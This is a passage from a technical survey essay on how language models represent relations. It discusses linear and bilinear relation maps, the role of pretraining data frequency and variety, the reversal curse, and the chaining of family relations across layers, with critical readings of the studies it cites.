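For example, Swish, an activation function in many of these models, multiplies $x$ by the logistic function of $x$. At $x = 2$, the logistic function is 0.88, so Swish returns 1.76. If we freeze the 0.88, we get the linear function $0.88x$, which matches Swish at 2. At −2, however, it gives −1.76, while Swish gives −0.24. It also misestimates the effect of small changes around 2, because its slope is 0.88 and Swish's slope there is 1.09. Golden's matrices therefore differ from the Jacobians that Hernandez and colleagues used, which contain the true slopes.

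A matrix that reproduces a model's output exactly on a single input is not evidence of structure, because for any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top / (x^\top x)$ maps $x$ to $y$. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights, layer by layer.

One of the test prompts was "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama-3.1-8B continues with "Golden". *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, an earlier version of the paper, decodes the strongest directions in each layer's matrices into tokens. In the early layers the tokens are unintelligible. In the middle layers words for bridges appear, followed by places around San Francisco such as Oakland. This seems to show an association between Marin and its surroundings, and it involves the full context, which the bigram tables leave out.

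However, Golden has to recalculate the matrices for every text, and according to the earlier version, they change drastically even a short distance from the original input. We therefore can't treat the matrix at "Marin" as a stored rule for places.

In an experiment in the earlier version, Golden took the matrices from the prompt "The Golden Gate", applied them to other texts and mixed the result into a later layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. When prompted to say what someone saw in New York, Gemma 3 12B described a nonexistent Broadway show of that name. The matrices clearly affected the output, but they added the same topic to every text. A map for a relation should return a different object for each subject.

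A direct test would be to calculate the matrices for "The capital of France is" and apply them to the embeddings of "The capital of Austria is". If the result was "Vienna", the matrices would contain an operation that applies to both countries, whereas if it was "Paris", they would be specific to the first prompt.

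## How much of the structure comes from pretraining, and what in the data produces it?

A probe can succeed on an untrained network. A transformer with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and its attention blocks still mix these vectors across positions. To find the agent in a sentence like "The dog bit the child", a probe may often need only hidden states that preserve the words and their order, because English sentences usually name the agent first. So the structure that a probe finds in a trained model need not come from training.

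Comparing the model with an untrained network of the same design shows how much of a result comes from the architecture, the input and the probe, but not what in the training text produced the rest. Measuring the model at checkpoints (copies saved during training) shows when structure appears, but almost everything in a model improves during training, so two things that improve together may be unrelated. Retraining on changed data can identify a cause. This takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly do it with small models and artificial text, and the results may not carry over to large models.

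### Comparison with untrained networks

Some popular measures fail the first of these tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models and to versions with random weights. In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states about equally well, and their directions seemed about equally easy to explain. Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the Jacobians linking such directions across a block are much sparser in trained networks, and the polar probe's correlations were near zero in an untrained copy of the model.

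In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) made this comparison for semantic roles (who did what to whom). They trained four small transformers on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then froze the transformer layers. The model read a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and a linear readout had to mark where the answer starts and ends. The readout was scored by F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer.

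| Parameters in the layers | Untrained layers | Pretrained layers | Gain | Gain with word embeddings also frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 12.1 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 18.1 | 2.7 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 18.6 | 3.6 |

The main result is the gain of 12 to 19 points, but Griffiths and Musolesi trained the token embeddings as well as the readout, because the models had never seen the token that separates the question from the sentence. In the smallest model, the embedding matrix has about 3.9 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as the frozen layers. Training can adjust the embeddings to give the frozen layers inputs that suit the task, and this may be easier with pretrained layers.

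The last column shows a stricter version that trained only the separator's embedding and the readout. The gain was much smaller and was statistically significant only in the two larger models. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that one trainable token may be too narrow a channel for the smaller models. They also trained probes on individual layers without adapting the model, and these scored 10% to 26%. At checkpoints during pretraining, the scores of such probes levelled off within the first 10 to 20 epochs, and scores for the embeddings stayed about 10 points below those for the transformer layers.

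Pretraining therefore seems to add some information about roles, but probably much less than the headline gain suggests. The experiment tests only roles within a sentence the model has just read, so it doesn't show where stored relations such as *capital* come from.

### Removing neurons for particular roles

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for feed-forward neurons whose activity distinguished the roles. They set the weights of the neurons for one role to zero, fine-tuned the model on the task and measured how well it answered questions about that role. The table gives the change in F1 in percentage points.

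| Role | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

They conclude that neurons for time matter at every model size, while neurons for agents help small models and interfere in large ones. The evidence for this is weak, because each number comes from a single run and the models scored below 14% on agents even before any neurons were removed. The scores for time are all multiples of 1/41, so a drop of 2.4 or 4.9 points is probably one or two questions out of 41.

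Their repetition on GPT-2 and Pythia is more reliable, because it used five random seeds and compared the results with those from removing random neurons. This time they removed the neurons after training the readout, without retraining it. Removing agent neurons lowered the score by 9.4 points in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and by 0.8 with 355 million. In Pythia, it lowered the score by 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and raised it by 0.5 at 410 million, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Agent neurons seem to matter less in larger models, but the repetition gives no good evidence that removing them helps. The time neurons hardly mattered in the smaller GPT-2.

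### Counting facts in the training data

If pretraining produces relational structure, differences in the training data might explain why some relations have good linear maps and others don't. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this with Hernandez and colleagues' factual relations. They counted how often each subject and its object occurred together in the data, as a proxy for how often the text stated the fact. "France" and "Paris" would count towards the capital relation even in a passage that never said Paris was the capital.

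The co-occurrence counts for the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters come from their reconstructed training batches. These counts cover some 10,000 names in about 2 trillion tokens, and two names co-occur if they appear in the same training sequence. Each of eight checkpoints, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion, could therefore be matched with what the model had seen by then. GPT-J's batches were unavailable, so its counts are of co-occurrences in whole documents of its training data.

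They then fitted the Jacobian map for each relation, again from eight examples, and judged it mainly by how often edits based on it worked. They preferred this measure to faithfulness because an early checkpoint may give the same answer to every input, and a map can trivially match that answer.

The success of the edits correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred, and less strongly with the frequencies of the subjects (0.66) and objects (0.59) alone. Edits worked more than 90% of the time when that average was above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. These thresholds applied at every stage of training, so a relation with enough co-occurrences could already have a good map at 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training.

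This is good evidence that exposure matters more than the length of training. But the thresholds are averages over each relation, so a few very common pairs could raise an average even if most of the facts are rare. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps.

The strength of the correlation also depends on how one measures it. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with the frequency of the object and only 0.14 with that of the subject. They used 28 relations, counted whole documents and compared ranks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Faithfulness correlated more strongly, at 0.74, with their ranking from the prompt "X is known for".

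### Predicting the data from the model

Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting how often a name occurred in training from measurements of the language model. They trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, on all but one relation and tested it on the remaining one. Its inputs were the language model's accuracy and confidence in the right answer, with or without the scores for the linear map. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the actual count.

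Adding the map scores raised accuracy for objects by about 30 percentage points, to roughly 70%. The table shows how the predictor performed when trained on one language model and tested on another.

| Frequency to predict | Language model tested | With map scores | Without map scores | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
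| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The map scores clearly contain information about frequency that accuracy and confidence don't. But they did little to help predict co-occurrence, even though it is the count most closely related to the maps. One reason is that most co-occurrence counts were close to the average, so it was hard to do better than guessing the average.

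Individual predictions could be far off. Princess Diana's name occurred 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the predictor estimated 5,826 occurrences for her as the mother of Prince William and 131 for her as the mother of Prince Harry.

### Does frequency cause linearity?

Models also know frequent facts well, so linearity might result from knowledge rather than frequency. The edits' success correlated with OLMo-7B's accuracy on a relation at 0.74, slightly less than with co-occurrence. Merullo and colleagues say they can't establish a cause because that would require retraining models on altered data.

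Their most interesting exceptions are relations where accuracy and linearity differ. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked only 44% of the time, and the star and constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The relation seems to have stayed nonlinear because it was rare, but the model could have answered some of these questions without having learned the fact, since a name such as "rho01 Cnc", which Rohweder and colleagues mention for another reason, contains the abbreviation for its constellation, Cancer. For the country a food comes from, edits worked more often than the model answered correctly at one point in training (65% versus 42%).

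Rohweder and colleagues provide a small comparison within one relation. Their test of swapped offsets used nine countries from the original dataset and 13 they added, which are rarer in text. OLMo-3-7B gave the correct capital for all 22, but the map worked for seven of the nine original countries and five of the 13 added ones. Accuracy can't explain that difference, although the model may have been less confident about the rarer countries.

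The best evidence that linearity isn't just another measure of knowledge comes from *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026). Mehri and Schütze gave each answer of a known relation an arbitrary label. For example, if Europe is labelled "crab" and Asia "zebra", the new relation links Paris to "crab". They fine-tuned models on the labels for some places, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave the right labels to other places.

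In each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, success on new subjects after fine-tuning correlated across 70 relations with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before fine-tuning. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.92, and between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the frequency of the subjects, and the numbers of subjects and answers. Two relations that a model recalls equally well can therefore differ in how linearly it stores them, and this difference helps predict how well the model does on new subjects after fine-tuning.

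The study doesn't show where the difference came from. It controlled for how often subjects occur but not for how often they occur with their objects. It also included only answers shared by at least five subjects, which excludes one-to-one relations like capitals. The result may therefore apply more to sorting subjects into classes than to relations in general.

### Components during training

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, used training checkpoints to study the model components behind factual answers. They tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts at 40 points between 5,000 and 200,000 training steps, and again at the end of training. Accuracy first reached 80% at 25,000 steps for a group of mostly geographical relations, such as capitals, but only at 70,000 steps for relations whose answers are people's names, such as CEOs. The correct name was usually among the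 model's top ten candidates well before it ranked first.

For each predicted token, they traced the computation backwards and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They called a component general if it was involved in predicting more than 10% of the tokens in their sentences. Among the rest, they picked out those involved in more than 10% of a relation's answers, and then those involved only in the answers to particular facts.

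| Role of attention heads | First checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Particular facts | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads, out of 1,024 | 113 | 423 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that attention heads first take on general roles and later specialise. That order is plausible, but the distinction between relation heads and fact heads rests on a very small difference. Each relation has only 12 to 20 facts, so a head involved in answering one of them counts as a fact head, and a head involved in answering two usually counts as a relation head. A head can therefore count as a relation head without performing an operation shared across the relation's facts.

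The thin line may also explain some of the turnover. Heads for particular facts changed most. Their overlap between the finished model and the last checkpoint before it was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that checkpoint was at step 200,000 and training continued to about step 650,000, so the low overlap isn't evidence of rapid change at the end.

Most of the 32 feed-forward blocks stayed general throughout, but several switched to relation roles at around 35,000 to 40,000 steps, when accuracy passed 80%. The researchers used a 90% threshold for these blocks, and they warn that a block with many neurons may look general even if its neurons specialise. They traced contributions without removing any components, so we don't know which heads the model needed. But the study shows that the components involved in an answer can keep changing long after the model first gets it right, much as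 the tables of word pairs did.

### What frequency is mixed up with

In natural text, a frequent fact also tends to appear in more wordings and more kinds of document, and its entities tend to have familiar names. Even counting how often a fact appears is difficult. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, point out that "Buffalo" can mean a city or a football team, and that a text may call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". They linked the mentions in English Wikipedia to specific entities and trained 12 models on the text, with up to a billion parameters and about 4,000 checkpoints in total. When they used these links to search for an entity, over 97% of the passages they found were relevant, compared with 84% when they searched by the entity's main name and 27% when they included its other names.

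Even with better counts, frequency didn't fully determine what the models learned. The largest model learned some facts it had seen only 1 to 10 times and forgot some it had seen more than 1,000 times. Among frequent facts, the text more often named both entities explicitly for those the model got right. Frequency may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) finds that, in models trained on speech to children, co-occurrence explains early gains in connecting words with the surrounding scene, but not later ones.

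### Same facts, different wording

The clearest causal evidence comes from models trained on artificial text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order. The models memorised the text almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

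| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings per person, shuffled order | 96.6% |

The model apparently failed because it had learned to predict the employer from the whole preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name. When the model was trained on one biography per person, a nearly linear probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. With five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe identified all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

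Even larger models that had seen each biography 1,350 times failed to answer questions about the other half. By Merullo and colleagues' method of counting, each name had occurred with its employer 1,350 times, more than OLMo-7B's threshold of 1,000. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but exposure alone isn't always enough. Some of the apparent effect of frequency in natural text may be due to variety.

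Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities. This made facts about everyone else much easier to extract, even though the others still had one biography each. If the model stored each person's facts independently, the celebrities' biographies shouldn't have helped. The result is evidence that varied text can lead a model to store the same kinds of facts in a common format.

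### An experiment that could separate the causes

The biography results don't show whether variety has the same effect in a large model trained on ordinary text. Researchers could test this by adding invented facts to a normal pretraining corpus and independently varying the number of mentions, wordings and possible objects. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) generates a training corpus from random triples, but without natural text around it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) removes the evidence for a single grammatical rule throughout pretraining.

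The experiment would need a control in which the same names and objects appear equally often but are paired at random each time. If linear maps worked as well on these random pairings as on consistent facts, they would reflect familiarity with the words rather than knowledge of the relation. The experiment would also need to compare relations on which the model is equally accurate and confident. If more mentions still produced better maps, frequency would have an effect beyond making the facts better known. If more mentions helped only when their wording varied, the variety would be the more likely cause.

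Experiments should also vary how often facts appear within a relation. Suppose the training data contains two invented relations, each with 50 facts that appear 20 times each, and the second also has 500 facts that appear thousands of times. If a map fitted on other facts from the same relation works better for the rare facts in the second relation than for those in the first, the common facts must have changed how the model stores the rare ones. Editing the rare subjects with that map would then test whether the model also uses the shared structure.

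## Does the recovered structure support inverses and chains of relations?

If Ben's mother is Ana, then Ben is Ana's child. If Ana's mother is Eve, then Eve is Ben's grandmother. These conclusions follow from rules that hold for everyone, so a knowledge graph doesn't need a separate entry for each one. A language model might handle *mother* the same way for every person and still not link it to the inverse relation, *child*. So we need separate evidence that the model's relations can be reversed and chained.

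### Running a relation backwards

Suppose Ana is the mother of Ben and Cleo, and Eve is the mother of Ana. Give Ben the vector (1, 0, 0, 0), Cleo (0, 1, 0, 0), Ana (0, 0, 1, 0) and Eve (0, 0, 0, 1). The matrix for *mother* then has a row for each child and a column for each mother:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

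The bilinear score $s^\top M o$ is 1 when $s$ is Ben and $o$ is Ana, and 0 when they are swapped. Because the score is a single number, it equals its transpose, $o^\top M^\top s$, so $M^\top$ is the matrix for *child*. The third row of $M^\top$, which is Ana's, has a 1 for each of her two children.

A linear map has to send Ben and Cleo to the same point, so no function can send that point back to both of them. The pseudoinverse returns (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), halfway between the two children. That is still nearer to them than to anyone else, but the average of everyone born in Germany would not identify any one person. Transposing the bilinear matrix avoids this, because both children can score high.

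We can chain relations by multiplying their matrices. For example, $M^2$ links Ben and Cleo to Eve, their maternal grandmother. This works here because the four vectors are at right angles to each other and have length 1, but it can fail with other vectors.

Transposing also requires Ana to have the same vector when the question is about her as when she is the answer. But in a transformer, the hidden state at "Ana" in a prompt can be very different from the one that leads the model to output "Ana".

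### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models trained on a fact in one direction also learn it in reverse. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training text gave 30 facts only with the description first and 30 only with the name first, each in 30 wordings. Another 30 appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

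| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a question reversed the training order, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned even a weak association in that direction.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent in these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This test is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each order.

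Newer models do much better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They kept only facts that a model could complete in the original passage, then asked about them in the text's order and in reverse. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the text's order and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4's, because the facts are different and other texts may state them in the opposite order.

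Multiple-choice questions were no harder in the reverse direction than in the forward one. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it. However, a model could answer these questions using only the forward direction. If asked to pick Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son from a list that includes Tom Cruise, it could recall who Tom Cruise's mother is. Written reasoning might help in the same way, by letting the model propose names and check them.

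### When the fact is in the prompt

The reversal curse applies to facts that a model has to recall from its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. Attention can then reach both names, so the model may only have to copy the one that isn't in the question.

Smaller models don't always invert a relation stated in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 preferred a wrong name when it was given "The son of Michael is John" and asked for John's father. Direction can also matter when the prompt contains a whole table. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a model learned to follow several steps through a table almost perfectly when each step went from left to right, but it stalled when it had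 to find an entry on the right and return the one on the left.

In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) gave five small models a sentence and asked for the relation from one person to another. The options were a relation, its inverse and an unrelated one. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 25% in one direction and 67% in the other, and Qwen2.5-7B scored below 3% in both.

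Scores that far below guessing suggest a problem with the question. In the paper's example, the correct relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels is "child", presumably because Aage is the child of Niels. But one version of the prompt defines "child" as meaning that the subject has the object as a child, which would make the answer "father", so a model could understand the sentence and still be marked wrong.

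### What left-to-right training leaves out

Next-token training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rewards the model for predicting her name from his. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this training doesn't directly reinforce predicting his name from hers.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model, which stores its facts in one weight matrix, does not learn the inverse of a relation when it is trained in only one direction. One block of the matrix links children to parents, and another links parents to children. If training includes only child-to-parent facts, the parent-to-child block ends up as zeros. Given a parent, the model then scores the correct child no higher than any other child.

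Training objectives other than next-token prediction can help models reverse facts. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reversed about 80% of facts in a task where Llama reversed none. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures also occur in models whose attention runs in both directions.

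Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, identified what the training must include. They compared BERT-style masked training with a method that puts a masked copy of a sentence before the full one in an ordinary left-to-right model. In a control, they never masked the entity that the reversed question asks for.

| Facts | BERT-style masking | Masked copy, left-to-right model | Entity never masked |
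|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The successful models still didn't seem to have a single representation for both directions. The hidden state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and linear probes found no consistent shift between the two that would distinguish a fact and its reverse from two different facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store a separate entry for each direction, although they note that a nonlinear link is possible. Correct answers in both directions are therefore not good evidence that a model treats one relation as the inverse of the other.

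### Bilinear structure in invented families

*Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a link in transformers trained from scratch. The data describe 1,000 families of ten people, with eight relations such as *husband*, *mother* and *son*. For half the families, the training text contains all 36 facts about each family. For the rest, it leaves out every fact about who someone's father or mother is, and the model has to infer these from the other 24.

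Kim and colleagues trained 27 models with different random seeds and strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Every model learned the training facts perfectly. The models trained with weak decay all did badly on the missing parents. With stronger decay, some still failed and others got nearly everything right. Each family has only three mothers and three fathers, so a model that ignored the child could score about 33%.

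They compared a model that scored above 98% with one that scored below 40%, using three probes. The linear probe is the Jacobian map of Hernandez and colleagues, the translational probe adds a fixed vector, and the bilinear probe fits a matrix $M_r$ for each relation:

$$\min_{M_r}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X_r - A M_r A^\top \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert M_r \rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ is a person's hidden state. $X_r$ is a table with a 1 wherever the relation holds, and $\lambda$ penalises large matrices. The researchers fitted the probes on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. In the successful model, the bilinear probe peaked at over 95% accuracy in layers 6 to 9 of 12, while the other two probes stayed near or below 33%. In the unsuccessful model, all three did badly.

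This is good evidence that the successful model represents family relations consistently, but the comparison between probes isn't entirely fair. The bilinear probe was trained on a full table of 1,250 people, whereas the linear map came from derivatives at ten examples, though using 500 didn't help. The linear map also had to predict a state in the last layer, while the bilinear probe compared two states in the same layer. A linear map fitted by regression within that layer might have worked too. If $Ws + b$ is close to the right person's vector, its dot product with that vector will usually be high.

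Kim and colleagues also found that the transposed matrix for *husband* identifies wives, and the transposed matrix for *sister* identifies brothers. However, this follows from how they fitted the matrices. In their families, the table for *wife* is the transpose of the table for *husband*, and both fits use the same hidden states, so the best matrix for one is the transpose of the best matrix for the other. The result adds nothing to the finding that the ordinary probe works for both relations. They didn't test transposes on parents and children, where one person can have several counterparts.

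Testing products of matrices is more informative because the test could have failed even if each probe worked. The product of the matrices for *mother* and *husband* identified fathers, again best in layers 6 to 9. With the score $s^\top M o$, the product should be $M_{\text{mother}}M_{\text{husband}}$, since we go from child to mother and then to her husband. Kim and colleagues write the matrices in the opposite order, as is usual when composing functions.

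### Editing one fact and checking the others

If a model links its relations, changing one fact should change the facts that follow from it. Kim and colleagues tested this with 50 edits per model. In each edit, they trained the output weights of one feed-forward block on a single new fact, that a woman had a different husband. They then checked whether the model named her as the new husband's wife and her children as his.

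Both the successful and unsuccessful models learned the new husband almost perfectly, but only the successful ones updated most of the related facts. They also preserved unrelated facts better. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy explained 94% of the variation in how well edits spread.

That figure doesn't establish that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. The two measures would rise together anyway if most models learned the family rules either well or hardly at all. Edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, earlier than the layers where the probe worked best. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits need to reach the representation while it is still forming. A direct test of the bilinear structure's role would be to disrupt the directions that the bilinear matrices use and see whether edits stop spreading.

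### Learning the rule from enough examples

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* attributes failed reversals to word order instead. It trains GPT-2-style models on groups of seven facts about invented people, including both directions of relations such as father and son. It then gives the models a new statement in the prompt, of the form "A is the father of B", and asks them to complete "B is the son of".

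With 2,000 groups, the models almost never succeeded. With 10,000, they were right 95% of the time. Variety mattered as well. With 10,000 groups but only one version of each group's text, accuracy was 13.5%. The original GPT-2 showed a similar jump when the researchers trained it further:

| Groups of facts in further training | Inverse relations | Symmetric relations, such as friend |
|---|---|---|
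| 0 | 6% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 23% |
| 30,000 | 38% | 38% |
| 50,000 | 99% | 99% |

The sharp rise shows that the models learned something general, because the names in the prompts were new, but they may not have learned the meaning of "son". The prompt contains only two people, so a model could succeed by copying the name it hasn't just read, a kind of shortcut the researchers acknowledge. A better test would add a third person who is related to B in another way.

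The models also had to recall facts from their weights. Here the researchers separated word order from meaning by asking different questions about a fact that the training text stated only as "A is the father of B".

| Question | Answer | Same order as in training? | Uses the inverse relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the father of whom? | B | yes | no |
| Who is the son of A? | B | yes | yes |
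| Who is the father of B? | A | no | no |
| B is the son of whom? | A | no | yes |

Accuracy was far higher on the questions that kept the training order, whether or not they used the inverse relation. Symmetric relations such as *friend* showed the same gap. When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared. A diffusion model, which doesn't generate text from left to right, also had almost no gap on the facts it had memorised.

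"Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence, so not knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father" can't explain a failure to answer it. This is strong evidence that order alone can cause the reversal curse, but weaker evidence that the models understood the inverse. The people in each fact were drawn at random, so A was usually linked to only one other person, and a model could answer correctly by ignoring the word "son" and naming that person.

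### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two studies agree that transformers can learn a rule about inverses from examples involving other people, but they disagree about why models fail. Kim and colleagues argue that the model lacks the right internal structure, which left-to-right training can supply. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* argues that the model has learned the relation but can't use it in the reverse of the text's order.

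Order can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues' successful models also learned from left to right. But their training data put all of a family's facts in one document, in 1,000 different orders. A child's name therefore often comes before a sentence that begins with the mother's name, so the model has to predict the mother's name with the child's name already in its context. This partly meets the condition that Coda-Forno and colleagues identified. The relatives also share a family name, so the model only has to choose a first name from a small group.

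The studies also used different weight decay. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* used 0.1, and all of Kim and colleagues' models with decay below 1 failed. Repeating the *Memorization* experiment with stronger decay, and Kim and colleagues' experiment with one fact per document, would help separate the causes.

### The same person as subject and as answer

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the reversal curse has another cause, which is that the model represents an entity differently when it reads the name than when it predicts it. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on facts in which every entity and relation had a single embedding. The models saw both directions for some entities and one direction for others. The models reversed the one-direction facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98.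 Standard models fail to reverse facts when names are made of several tokens.

Names that share tokens cause a further problem. If two people's names activate some of the same neurons, a training step that changes one person's representation also changes the other's. Wang and Sun found that a model designed to predict representations instead of tokens could reverse facts with such names, but did worse when more entities shared each part of a name.

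Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, explain mathematically how training could join the two roles. Suppose each entity has a vector $x$, the relations *successor* and *predecessor* have matrices $M_+$ and $M_-$, and a matrix $U$ reads out the answer. If applying $M_+$ to one entity's vector gives exactly the vector of its successor, then going forwards and back returns to the start:

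$$M_- M_+ x = x$$

If this holds for enough different entities, $M_-M_+$ must be the identity matrix. The model can then work out a predecessor it has never seen from the corresponding successor.

Training on one step at a time doesn't require the vector for a predicted entity to match its vector as a subject. We could replace every relation matrix $M$ with $GM$, and $U$ with $UG^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $G$. Every prediction would stay the same, but the two vectors would generally no longer match. Training on two steps with the middle entity hidden encourages them to match, because the model has to use its own intermediate result in the second step.

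In artificial worlds with inverses and similar rules, hiding the middle step in a chain of relations raised accuracy on unseen facts from under 1% to 96%. Detkov and Thomson then fine-tuned four language models on two versions of a set of facts about renamed people. Both versions included single facts, but the first named everyone in a chain ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), while the second left out the middle person ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The second version raised accuracy from about 1% to 45% for successor and predecessor, and to 73% for combining two relations into one, such as *grandparent*.

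Neither version helped with parent and child, even though the scoring ignored other correct answers such as siblings. A single-valued map can't invert this kind of relation. A bilinear score could represent it, but these experiments provide no evidence that the models learned one.

### Chaining relations across layers

In a chain of two relations, $r_2(r_1(e_0)) = e_2$, the middle entity $e_1 = r_1(e_0)$ is called the bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes two ways a model could find $e_2$, either by finding the bridge and then applying the second relation, or by representing the combined relation directly.

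Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, used CLUTRR, a generator of short family stories, to study how relations combine. In one story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". The main tests used chains of 2 to 10 relations. Since the answer is one token, the model has to combine the relations in its layers without writing out any steps.

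The researchers applied the logit lens to pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, the top predictions became family relations. In several of the larger models, the right answer began to emerge a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference and often failed. Models could also lose a correct answer in later layers. Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer for up to 50% of ten-step stories in its middle layers but only 10% at the end, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in.

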